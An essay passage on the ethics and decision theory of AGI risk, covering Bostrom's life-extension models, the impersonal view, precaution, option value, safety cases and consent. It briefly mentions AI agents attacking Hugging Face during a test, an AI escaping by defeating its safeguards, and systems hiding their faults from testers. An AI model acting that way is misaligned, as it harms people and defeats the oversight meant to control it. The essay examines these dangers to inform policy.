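Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks this disclaimer makes it too easy to disown reckless conclusions, and worries that politicians and AI companies will take the numbers literally. Bostrom told another critic that he wouldn't endorse the view behind the models as the whole truth about ethics. He said it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what that part implies.

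## Whose interests should count?

The models of acceptable risk mostly count people who are already alive. Counting everyone who might live later can reverse the models' conclusions, even if the assumptions about how dangerous AGI is and what it could do stay the same.

### People who exist and people who might

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Bostrom uses a simple version that counts only people alive today. The impersonal view also counts people who might live in the future, including those who will exist only if humanity survives.

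The person-affecting view is attractive because someone who never exists can't miss anything. A couple who decide against having a child don't wrong that child, however happy it would have been, but parents who neglect their child do wrong it. The philosopher Jan Narveson held in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. The view also avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", which is that, if only total well-being matters, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion very happy people.

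The view isn't necessarily selfish. An 80-year-old who holds it might oppose AGI for the sake of 20-year-old strangers.

The best-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and the waste leaks in 300 years. The policy slightly changes where people work and whom they meet, so the people alive after 300 years are not the people who would otherwise have lived. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the policy.

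*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues against every version of the view. It concludes that, other things being equal, people have a duty to create others who would enjoy good lives, and that this probably strengthens the case for preventing extinction. Many people will find this duty as hard to accept as permitting the careless burial of nuclear waste. Since both views have awkward consequences, it helps to know how much the choice between them matters for AGI.

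### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the impersonal view and estimated how many lives are lost if humanity takes longer to settle space. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. He made two estimates:

- A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay costs roughly 10²⁹ lives.
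- If only biological people count, and ten billion could live around each star, every second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years.

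This comparison depends only on the length of the future, because the number of lives lost per second multiplies both sides. People who find star-powered computers absurd can therefore still accept most of the argument. If humanity never left Earth and lasted another million years, one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of delay.

The argument assumes that future lives would be good, and that a larger total of good lives is better. It can also lead to alarming policies. Haggstrom recalls that his 2016 book criticised Bostrom's later claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Haggstrom was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this literally. A government that did so could justify sacrificing millions of living people for a minute reduction in risk.

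Bostrom had already considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive could expect to benefit from settling space, he wrote, existing people would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but one similar in scale to poverty and disease. If some of them had even a 1% chance of living long enough to benefit, they might gain so much that they should care about speed as well as safety. In his 2026 paper, he quantifies the trade-off between the two.

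### One gamble, two verdicts

Suppose launching AGI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces this risk by 1% of its current level each year. As in Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left and would have 1,400 after a successful launch.

| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 12% |
| Expected years of life for a person alive today | 1,120 | 380 |
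| Expected share of a billion-year future | 80% | 88% |

On the person-affecting view, waiting is a very bad choice because about 70% of the people alive today would die before the launch. Bostrom finds that the launch should happen immediately in this case at all three discount rates he tries.

On the impersonal view, launching now is a terrible choice. Waiting 50 years raises the chance of a good future by 8 percentage points and loses 0.000005% of that future. The best launch date on this view is about 1,440 years away, when the risk would be one in ten million.

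The long wait depends on humanity surviving it. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AGI, such as an engineered virus, destroys humanity, and suppose that a successful AGI would end this danger. If p is the current risk from AGI and λ is the rate at which it falls, waiting is worthwhile as long as λp > h(1 − p), or

p > h/(h + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the results are as follows:

| Yearly risk from other causes | Launch when the AGI risk is | Wait |
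|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 9% | 80 years |
| 0.25% or more | 20% | None |

Someone who counts every future generation could still want to launch AGI immediately if the world without it were dangerous enough. A yearly risk of 0.25%, or about 22% per century, is far above any plausible natural risk, but nobody knows how large the risk from future weapons is.

Many people probably hold views between the two. One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper suggested modelling people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the earlier example with a 50% risk and λ = 0.1, people who care only about their own lives should wait 9.5 years and accept a 19% risk. People willing to give up 10% of the life expectancy this gives them could wait about 20 years and reduce the risk to 7%. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to change the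 result a lot.

### Do living people care whether humanity continues?

Several critics of the 2026 paper objected that existing people care about more than their own lives. Haggstrom points out that he cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this preference out even though Haggstrom is alive. If it is good for people to get what they want, their wish for humanity to survive should count on the person-affecting view as well as the impersonal one.

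Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people have such preferences. He treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a plausible ethics, but argues that it describes actual politics better than the impersonal view does, because voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

One critic replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years and make climate policy for decades ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on their present citizens. They also run up debts for later generations to pay, so their overall effect on those generations may be negative.

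Bostrom is probably right about the spending, but the critic made the better point that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Another commenter took falling birth rates as evidence that people care little about posterity, but a couple who want one child instead of three may still be horrified by the thought that theirs will be the last generation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine learning that everyone left on Earth will die 30 days after the reader's own natural death. He expects many of their projects, such as cancer research, would then seem pointless to them, even though their own lives would be no shorter.

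Governments' behaviour is also a poor guide to what they should do. Bostrom notes that governments care relatively little about people in other countries, but he rightly counts those people equally in his model.

The same critic argued that, on the person-affecting view, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. If each of the last ten generations had taken a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of reaching the present. Bostrom's model doesn't imply that they should have done this, because they had no technology that offered a realistic chance of living for centuries. But it does allow a generation with such a technology to risk the whole future for its own benefit, which the critic found objectionable.

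### Would AI successors do just as well?

The impersonal case for delay assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize disputes this because AIs that wiped out humanity might go on to settle the galaxy, whereas an asteroid could leave Earth lifeless. Utilitarians think that well-being or satisfied preferences are equally valuable whoever has them. Barnett argues that a consistent utilitarian therefore has no reason to prefer human successors to AIs with equally good lives.

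He agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be a disaster. But he sees this as a loss to existing people, who would also lose from a delay because AI might cure their diseases. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He suggests that replacement by AI might not be much worse than what normally happens, which is that every generation dies and leaves the world to new people.

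The comparison with generations is weak because the young don't usually kill the old to replace them. The rest of the argument works only if an AI future would be almost exactly as good as a human one, or better. If v is the value of the AI future as a fraction of the human one, then in the example with a 20% risk, waiting 50 years gains 8% × (1 − v) of the future. When v is 0.99, the gain is 0.08%, which is still about 16,000 times the loss from the delay. When v is 1.01, a strict utilitarian should prefer the AIs to take over.

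Barnett says that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than ours, and we should suspend judgement until there is better evidence. That is reasonable, but on the impersonal view even a slight reason to expect either outcome would outweigh everything else.

Critics expect an AI future to be worse partly because AIs may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation might contain no well-being. Someone who sees a 50% chance of no well-being, and otherwise expects AI lives to be as good as human ones, should set v at 0.5. Barnett replies that many people who study these questions think consciousness depends on what a system computes, regardless of what it is made of. He adds that companies have strong reasons to build AIs that act like people with preferences, and that people who warn about AI takeover already assume AIs will have such preferences.

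His last point is too hasty. An AI can be dangerous merely by behaving as though it wants something. A plant grows towards the light, but few people think it matters to the plant whether it gets there. Whether a goal-directed AI would be any different is an open question.

AIs might also fill the universe with things that humans would consider worthless. One critic argued that we can expect to share many values with the next human generation, because it inherits our genes and culture. Barnett answers that AIs learn from human writing, and that humans disagree about values. He suggests reading the arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values", to see how parochial they sound. But the AIs in question would have killed eight billion people or pushed them aside, which suggests they would treat other minds badly, including other AIs. This objection wouldn't apply to AIs that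 people had freely chosen as their successors.

Other critics accept that they are partial to humanity. One said that living people owe something to the generations before and after them and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. Barnett is also partial, but to his family, his friends and other people now alive. He compares concern for the species as such to a nationalism that values the nation above its inhabitants.

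Barnett uses a thought experiment to argue that most people don't share this concern. Everyone could have 100 years in utopia, followed by a painless death and replacement by conscious aliens. Or they could have two hellish years, followed by a painful death and replacement by new humans. He expects most people to choose utopia, and he is surely right. But the alternative involves so much suffering that choosing utopia shows only that people care more about other things than about the survival of the species.

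Barnett is right that a preference for humans isn't utilitarian, but people who want their grandchildren to inherit the world don't need utilitarianism to justify that wish. His argument is a serious problem mainly for those who defend delay by adding up well-being across the whole future while assuming that only humans can have it.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Even if only living people count, their interests conflict. Bostrom argues for launching earlier to help the worst-off, and he counts the old among them, along with the sick and the poor.

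It isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young, because although they have fewer years left, they have already lived more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He thinks their claims to the dose are equal, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger. If years already lived counted against a patient, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible.

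He therefore thinks it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which in this example are the same. In rich countries, people of about 80 would then count as the worst-off. Younger people can expect to live longer because medicine will keep improving, and centenarians have already lived longer. This again favours an early launch. In poor countries the answer is less clear, because so many children die.

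The example leaves out the main conflict over AGI, though. Neither patient has reached old age, whereas an 80-year-old who wants to launch AGI has already had the decades of life that a 20-year-old would be risking. People who think everyone should have a fair chance of reaching old age have good reason to give the 20-year-old's interests more weight.

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Their youth therefore doesn't imply that they would prefer a longer wait for AGI. His claim is about what would benefit them, not what they say they want.

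Poor people may also have less to lose, but that is partly because richer people have chosen not to help them more. Vaccines, clean water and cash would improve many of their lives without any risk of extinction, and would give them more reason to wait for a safer AGI. Their poverty is a better argument for providing these things now than for risking everyone's lives.

The people with the power to delay AGI may not be typical either. Bostrom suggests that they could always be people who are neither very old nor very ill and would personally benefit from waiting for decades. After those decades, new leaders in the same position might decide to wait again. But he also notes that some people may want to hurry for profit, influence or glory, which seems a more immediate concern while companies are competing to build AGI.

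### Does fear of extinction make people act?

The figure of ten million years depends on valuing a good life equally whenever someone lives it. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, even an endless future is worth only as much as 100 years at the starting value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies one year of delay instead of ten million. In the example with a 20% risk, people with this discount rate should launch immediately even if they count future generations, because another year's delay would lose 0.8% of the future's value and preserve only 0.2%.

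Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it gives lives less weight merely for coming later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would be worse than 20,000 deaths 1,000 years from now.

A better reason for discounting is that the future may never arrive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how this risk affects people's patience. Each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of each successive year by (1 − M)(1 − m), since either kind of death would stop them from enjoying it.

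People who care about their descendants as much as themselves have less reason to worry about ordinary deaths, because births replace those who die. If b is the birth rate, they multiply by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) instead. When births balance deaths, this is just 1 − M, because having children protects a family line against the death of any one member but not against extinction.

If such a family comes to believe that the yearly risk of extinction is 1% rather than 0.1%, it will value a benefit in 50 years at 61% of the same benefit today, down from 95%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They think this may help explain why governments neglect the risks from AI, pandemics and climate change.

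They allow one exception. If people believe that a measure such as pausing dangerous AI development will lower the risk, they can support it and become more patient at the same time. This is a large exception, because few people would support a safety measure they didn't expect to work.

The incentive may still be weaker. In the model, a family whose consumption stays constant can expect 1/M years' worth of future value, which is 1,000 years if the annual risk M is 0.1% and 100 years if it is 1%. Permanently halving the risk would add 1,000 years in the first case and only 100 in the second, but it would double the family's expected future in both, which is a strong reason to act.

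It is also unclear how much a higher extinction risk would change people's behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year. An extra percentage point would barely change that rate. It would matter more to governments that used a low discount rate for long-term decisions.

More importantly, the model assumes that the danger is the same every year, while many people think of AGI as a danger that humanity has to get through once. Suppose the family faces a single 20% risk from AGI now and a 0.1% yearly risk afterwards. Removing the AGI risk would add 200 years to its expected future, or 500 years if the AGI risk were 50%. A family more worried about AGI would therefore have more reason to prevent the catastrophe.

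## How can a society decide when the probabilities are disputed?

However much people care about future generations, they need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to work out whether AGI is worth the risk. Informed people's estimates differ widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at about 99.9%.

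Suppose that good AGI is worth 100, ruin is worth −300, and declining to build AGI is worth 0. If the chance of ruin is p, building AGI is worth

100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p

This is almost 100 on LeCun's estimate and almost −300 on Yampolskiy's. The sign changes when the probability of ruin is 25%, the top of the range Dario Amodei gave in 2023. If ruin is valued at −900 instead, the sign changes at 10%, the bottom of his range.

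A government could average the estimates, but it would first have to decide whose to include and how to weight them, and the experts disagree about that too.

### When nobody knows the odds

In *We simply do not know*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. One old suggestion for dealing with uncertainty is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. With AGI, for instance, if the only outcomes listed are good AGI and ruin, ruin gets a probability of 50%. Adding a third outcome, in which AGI is merely disappointing, lowers that to 33%, although nobody has learned anything about AGI.

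Sunstein is more hopeful about cases where people can agree on a range. In the example, building AGI would be worthwhile at any chance of ruin between 5% and 20%, so people who agreed on that range wouldn't have to settle on one number. But the published estimates fall on both sides of 25%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that such unreliable numbers shouldn't guide policy at all, and that a state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this rule would strike down many existing laws. Governments already act on risks they can only guess at, such as pandemics. He also thinks that people can estimate the risk from AI using precedents. Machines already beat humans at chess, AI systems sometimes pursue aims that nobody intended, and humans have driven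 many less capable species to extinction.

Those precedents make the danger credible, but they are such loose analogies that one forecaster could use them to reach an estimate of 2% and another 60%.

### Facts or values?

If experts disagree about facts, more research might bring them together. If they disagree about values, they will have to bargain or vote. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) investigates which kind of disagreement it is, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers. The researchers had AI models break each guest's argument into premises and then compare 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

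The models then looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if the pair settled a more basic one. The remaining "root" disagreements were of these kinds:

| What they disagree about | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | Would many well-behaved AIs contain a dangerous one? | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? | 25.7% |
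| Present or past facts | Have people always found defences against new technologies? | 19.0% |
| Values | How much is safety worth compared with progress? | 11.1% |

The remaining 4% or so concerned definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit the pattern. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress that gives people time to fix mistakes, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control and that humanity would get no second chance.

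These results probably understate the importance of values in deciding whether to build AGI. The podcast guests were mostly discussing how dangerous AI is, and people who agree that the risk is 5% may still disagree about whether to take it. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the AI models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

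Still, it is encouraging that so much of the dispute is about how the world works, though that doesn't mean it will end soon. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months but produced little convergence. Some of the disputed forecasts are about how a superintelligence would behave, which people may be unable to check without building one. A society therefore needs a way to decide while its experts still disagree.

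### Avoiding the worst outcome

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for restricting an activity that might do grave harm, even before anyone has proved that it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of why people want such rules. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

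Versions of the precautionary principle differ in strength. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law, even though scientists disagree about whether the existential threat is real.

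The best-known precise version of the principle is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. This rule is far too cautious for everyday use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. A person following maximin would take the first and give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

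1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they can't accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

AGI fits most of these conditions fairly well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The attack on Hugging Face made loss of control seem more realistic than it did a year earlier, although Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that it could lead to extinction.

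The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein objects that people who eliminated the worst cases of AI would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Someone whose mother has dementia, for example, cares a lot about a cure.

Gardiner's supporters could reply that some losses are too great for any gain to compensate, so people should ignore the gains when extinction is possible. But few people live like that, and a society that did would have to give up anything with the slightest realistic chance of ending humanity. A better reply is that a society can decline AGI and still develop other AI. If narrower systems could provide most of the cures, the extra gain from AGI would be much smaller, and Gardiner's condition would be easier to meet. Whether maximin applies to AGI therefore depends partly on how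 good the alternatives are.

Sunstein's own principle is less demanding. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes special precautions against worst-case scenarios when an activity could be catastrophic. A government could spend more on preventing a disaster than the disaster's expected cost would justify, as a household does when it buys fire insurance, without being required to eliminate the risk at any price. This is a good reason to spend heavily on AGI safety research, but it does not settle how much benefit a society should give up to reduce the risk.

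Past arguments for precaution also give some reason for humility. Sunstein observes that philosophers once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

### Does precaution forbid abstaining too?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls strong versions of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a possible risk to health is enough to forbid building AGI, it is also enough to forbid not building it, since people would go on dying of diseases that AGI might have cured.

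The usual answer is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This works well for disease, which is terrible but doesn't threaten to end humanity, but less well for engineered viruses. If people abstained from AGI and someone could later release a virus that killed everyone, the worst case of abstaining would also be extinction, and people couldn't use maximin to choose.

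People would then have to ask which danger is more credible and what else they could do about each. They can prepare for a pandemic without AGI by building vaccine factories and controlling access to dangerous materials, but nobody yet has a tested way of making a superintelligence safe. So precaution probably favours not building AGI for now. That would change if the danger from viruses became much worse or alignment methods became much better.

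Another precautionary rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to lost benefits. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got if they had known how things would turn out. In the example, people who build AGI and are ruined get −300 when they could have had 0, so their regret is 300. People who decline AGI that would have turned out well have a regret of 100. The rule therefore favours declining, which keeps the greatest possible regret lower.

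But the numbers from Bostrom's simplest model give the opposite result. In that model, people get 1,400 more years of life if superintelligence succeeds, none if it ends in ruin, and 40 if they decline to build it. Maximin and minimax regret are both reasonable rules for being careful, but they lead to different choices here. Under maximin people should decline, because 40 years is better than none. Under minimax regret they should build, because declining could lose them 1,360 years, while building could lose them only 40.

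*There is no core to precaution* argues more generally that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution, and looks instead at the practices of navigators. A captain in fog doesn't need the probability of hitting something to know that the ship should slow down, because going slowly gives the lookout more time to see obstacles.

### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting can be valuable. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. If it waits, it may learn that the valley is more valuable than it thought, and it can still build the dam later if it chooses. Once it has flooded the valley, it can't use anything it learns. A project can therefore have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of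 keeping a choice open.

In the earlier example, suppose the chance of ruin is 30%. Building AGI now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

so declining, which is worth 0, is better. Now suppose people can wait for more research, and that the delay reduces the value of good AGI to 90.

- If the research identifies every ruinous case, people build only good AGI, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63.
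- If it misses a third of the ruinous cases, there is still a 10% chance of ruin, and waiting is worth 63 − 0.1 × 300 = 33.
- If it reveals nothing, building later would be worth 63 − 90 = −27. People should decline, so waiting is worth nothing.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn and whether they would act on bad news. Waiting would be worthless if a company had already decided to build AGI whatever the research showed.

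Waiting also makes the disputed probability less important. This table uses the research that misses a third of the ruinous cases:

| Chance of ruin | Build now | Wait, then build if the research finds no danger | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 88 | Build now |
| 5% | 80 | 80.5 | Wait, barely |
| 20% | 20 | 52 | Wait |
| 40% | −60 | 14 | Wait |
| 60% | −140 | −24 | Decline |

Anyone who puts the chance of ruin between about 5% and 47% should want to wait. People with estimates of 10% and 40% would disagree strongly about building AGI now, but they could agree to wait without settling their argument. LeCun and Yampolskiy still couldn't, because their estimates fall outside that range.

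There are good reasons to doubt that research would work so well. Researchers who study weaker systems may learn little about AGI, and a capable system might hide its faults during testing. In the example, waiting is better than declining only if research identifies at least 30% of the ruinous cases. False alarms would also make research less valuable, because people would reject some good AGI. Arrow and Fisher assume that people can still build the dam later, but old people who hope for a cure may die before a delayed AGI could help them.

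The biggest difficulty with waiting is that someone else may build AGI in the meantime. If a rival's AGI is exactly as dangerous, waiting is no worse than building now, since both lead to −20. But if a more reckless rival had a 50% chance of causing ruin, its project would be worth −100. If q is the chance that this rival builds during the wait, waiting is worth 33(1 − q) − 100q, which is better than building now only if q is below 40%.

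A company that thinks its rivals are both reckless and close behind can therefore persuade itself to take a gamble it would otherwise refuse. Each rival may be reasoning the same way and seeing itself as the careful one. Only people who can get everyone to wait can gain the full benefit of waiting.

### Limits from nuclear and industrial safety

Engineers have long had to decide how much risk of death is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says that an industrial activity should expose no member of the public to a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, and it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The agency also treats an accident that would kill 50 people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. In the United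 States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

AGI looks far too dangerous by these standards. A 10% chance of extinction would expose each person to as much risk as 1,000 years at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that accepting even a 10% risk would be wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other dangers.

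There are three problems with applying the limits to AGI. The first is that regulators designed them for local accidents. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that killed all 8.2 billion people would have the same average only if it happened once in 820 billion years, which is about 60 times the age of the universe. Humanity could hardly meet that standard even if it gave up technology, because natural disasters probably pose a greater risk than that.

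Another problem is that a power station produces electricity, which people can get in other ways, while AGI might save lives that nothing else could. Patients often accept a risk of 1% or more from heart surgery, and no regulator limits that risk to 1 in 10,000. But patients choose the risk for themselves, unlike people living near a chemical plant.

Nobody can measure AGI's risk accurately enough to compare it with a limit. Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in 10,000 trials. They usually avoid running so many trials by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together once in a million times.

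But safeguards aren't always independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, and five had suffered severe core damage. That is about one per 2,900 years of operation, more than three times the American target, although only one of the five reactors, at Three Mile Island, was in the United States. An AI trying to escape might defeat all three safeguards in the same way, so the true risk could be closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million.

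So the numbers don't transfer well to AI. The way regulators use them is more helpful, because regulators set the limit before they know whether a particular project will meet it, and the operator has to show that it does. An AI company under the same rule couldn't wait until it had spent billions on a system to decide how much risk was tolerable.

### Setting conditions in advance

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within a few months. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security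 adviser, among the signatories.

This is an attractive way to make AGI a conditional goal because people can support it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe or on whether superintelligence would ultimately be good. It also sensibly separates facts from values. Scientists would judge whether developers could control the system, the public would judge whether it was worth having, and the system would have to satisfy both groups.

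Both conditions are vague, though. If consensus means that 90% of qualified researchers agree, Yampolskiy couldn't block superintelligence by himself, but someone would still have to decide who was qualified. Nobody has said how small the remaining risk would have to be. The prohibition could become permanent if the conditions were read strictly, or end during a brief surge of optimism if they were read loosely. It also covers only superintelligence, so companies could still build AGI unless lawmakers extended it to systems that could automate AI research.

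Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that merely slowing AI development would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because safety researchers might use the extra time well. But he is right that slower progress isn't enough if nobody has agreed what would make people stop, because they could then wait for research and ignore the results.

Safety cases could make the scientific condition more precise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own platform and explain how it would prevent those failures.

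In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI developer might use to show that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it will stop working as systems improve. The other three require either much better controls than OpenAI had in July 2026 or much better knowledge of what AI systems aim at.

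Developers would need to make their case before training continued, not only before they released a product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and most ran on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A regulator could divide training into stages and require a new safety case before each one, with agreed warning signs that would stop the work. This would preserve some option value, because people would learn from each stage before deciding about the next.

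### Who could check?

Writing a safety case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would have an even stronger reason to make that assumption.

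Outside reviewers are more independent but know less. The investigators of the July attack, for example, had to rely on one of OpenAI's own models to read the records. To check a safety case properly, reviewers would need to choose what they examine, run their own tests, and use tools that the company didn't build. They would also need to be free to refuse approval without losing access or funding.

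Inspectors could check whether companies were obeying a prohibition more easily than they could check whether alignment research had succeeded. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the specialised chips that large training runs require and monitoring what people use them for. Nobody could judge from this information whether the research had succeeded, so it wouldn't help to decide when to lift the prohibition.

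Public support is easier to measure than safety, but the result depends on what people are asked. People will respond differently if asked whether they want AI that cures cancer than if asked whether they would accept a 5% chance of extinction to get it. A fair poll or referendum would have to state the risk, and voters could judge that risk only if the scientific review had come first.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no reviewer can currently tell a sound safety case for superintelligence from a merely persuasive one. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the builder, reviewers would have to refuse every application for now. Companies that wanted approval would then have a reason to fund research that might let reviewers tell the difference.

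## Who has the right to take the risk?

Even if reviewers could measure the danger from AGI accurately, somebody would still have to accept it on behalf of everyone else. At present a few companies do so without asking. Whether they have the right to depends on how much say people should have in the risks that others impose on them.

### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes. Nearly everyone would refuse, given a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

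Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the month Häggström was writing. No catastrophe followed, but a driver who lands the jump has still been reckless. Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the possible gains and losses from AI are much larger. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

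Superintelligence could offer far more than the five minutes a driver saves by jumping the bridge, but that difference doesn't clearly remove the need for consent. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death means losing an average of 146 days of life, far too much to risk for five minutes. In Bostrom's simplest model, people who survive the arrival of superintelligence gain 1,360 extra years of life. A closer comparison would have one passenger bleeding to death and the hospital across the bridge. Jumping might then be sensible, but the driver should still ask, and the two healthy passengers might say no.

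People would have to consent to the whole course of AI development, because accepting one risk doesn't mean accepting a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, and he calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

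Häggström knows of one earlier gamble on this scale. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely but weren't certain, and they went ahead. We now know it was impossible. The physicists could hardly have asked the public, because their project was a wartime secret. AI companies announce their aims openly, so they can't use secrecy as an excuse for not asking.

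### From unanimity to a majority

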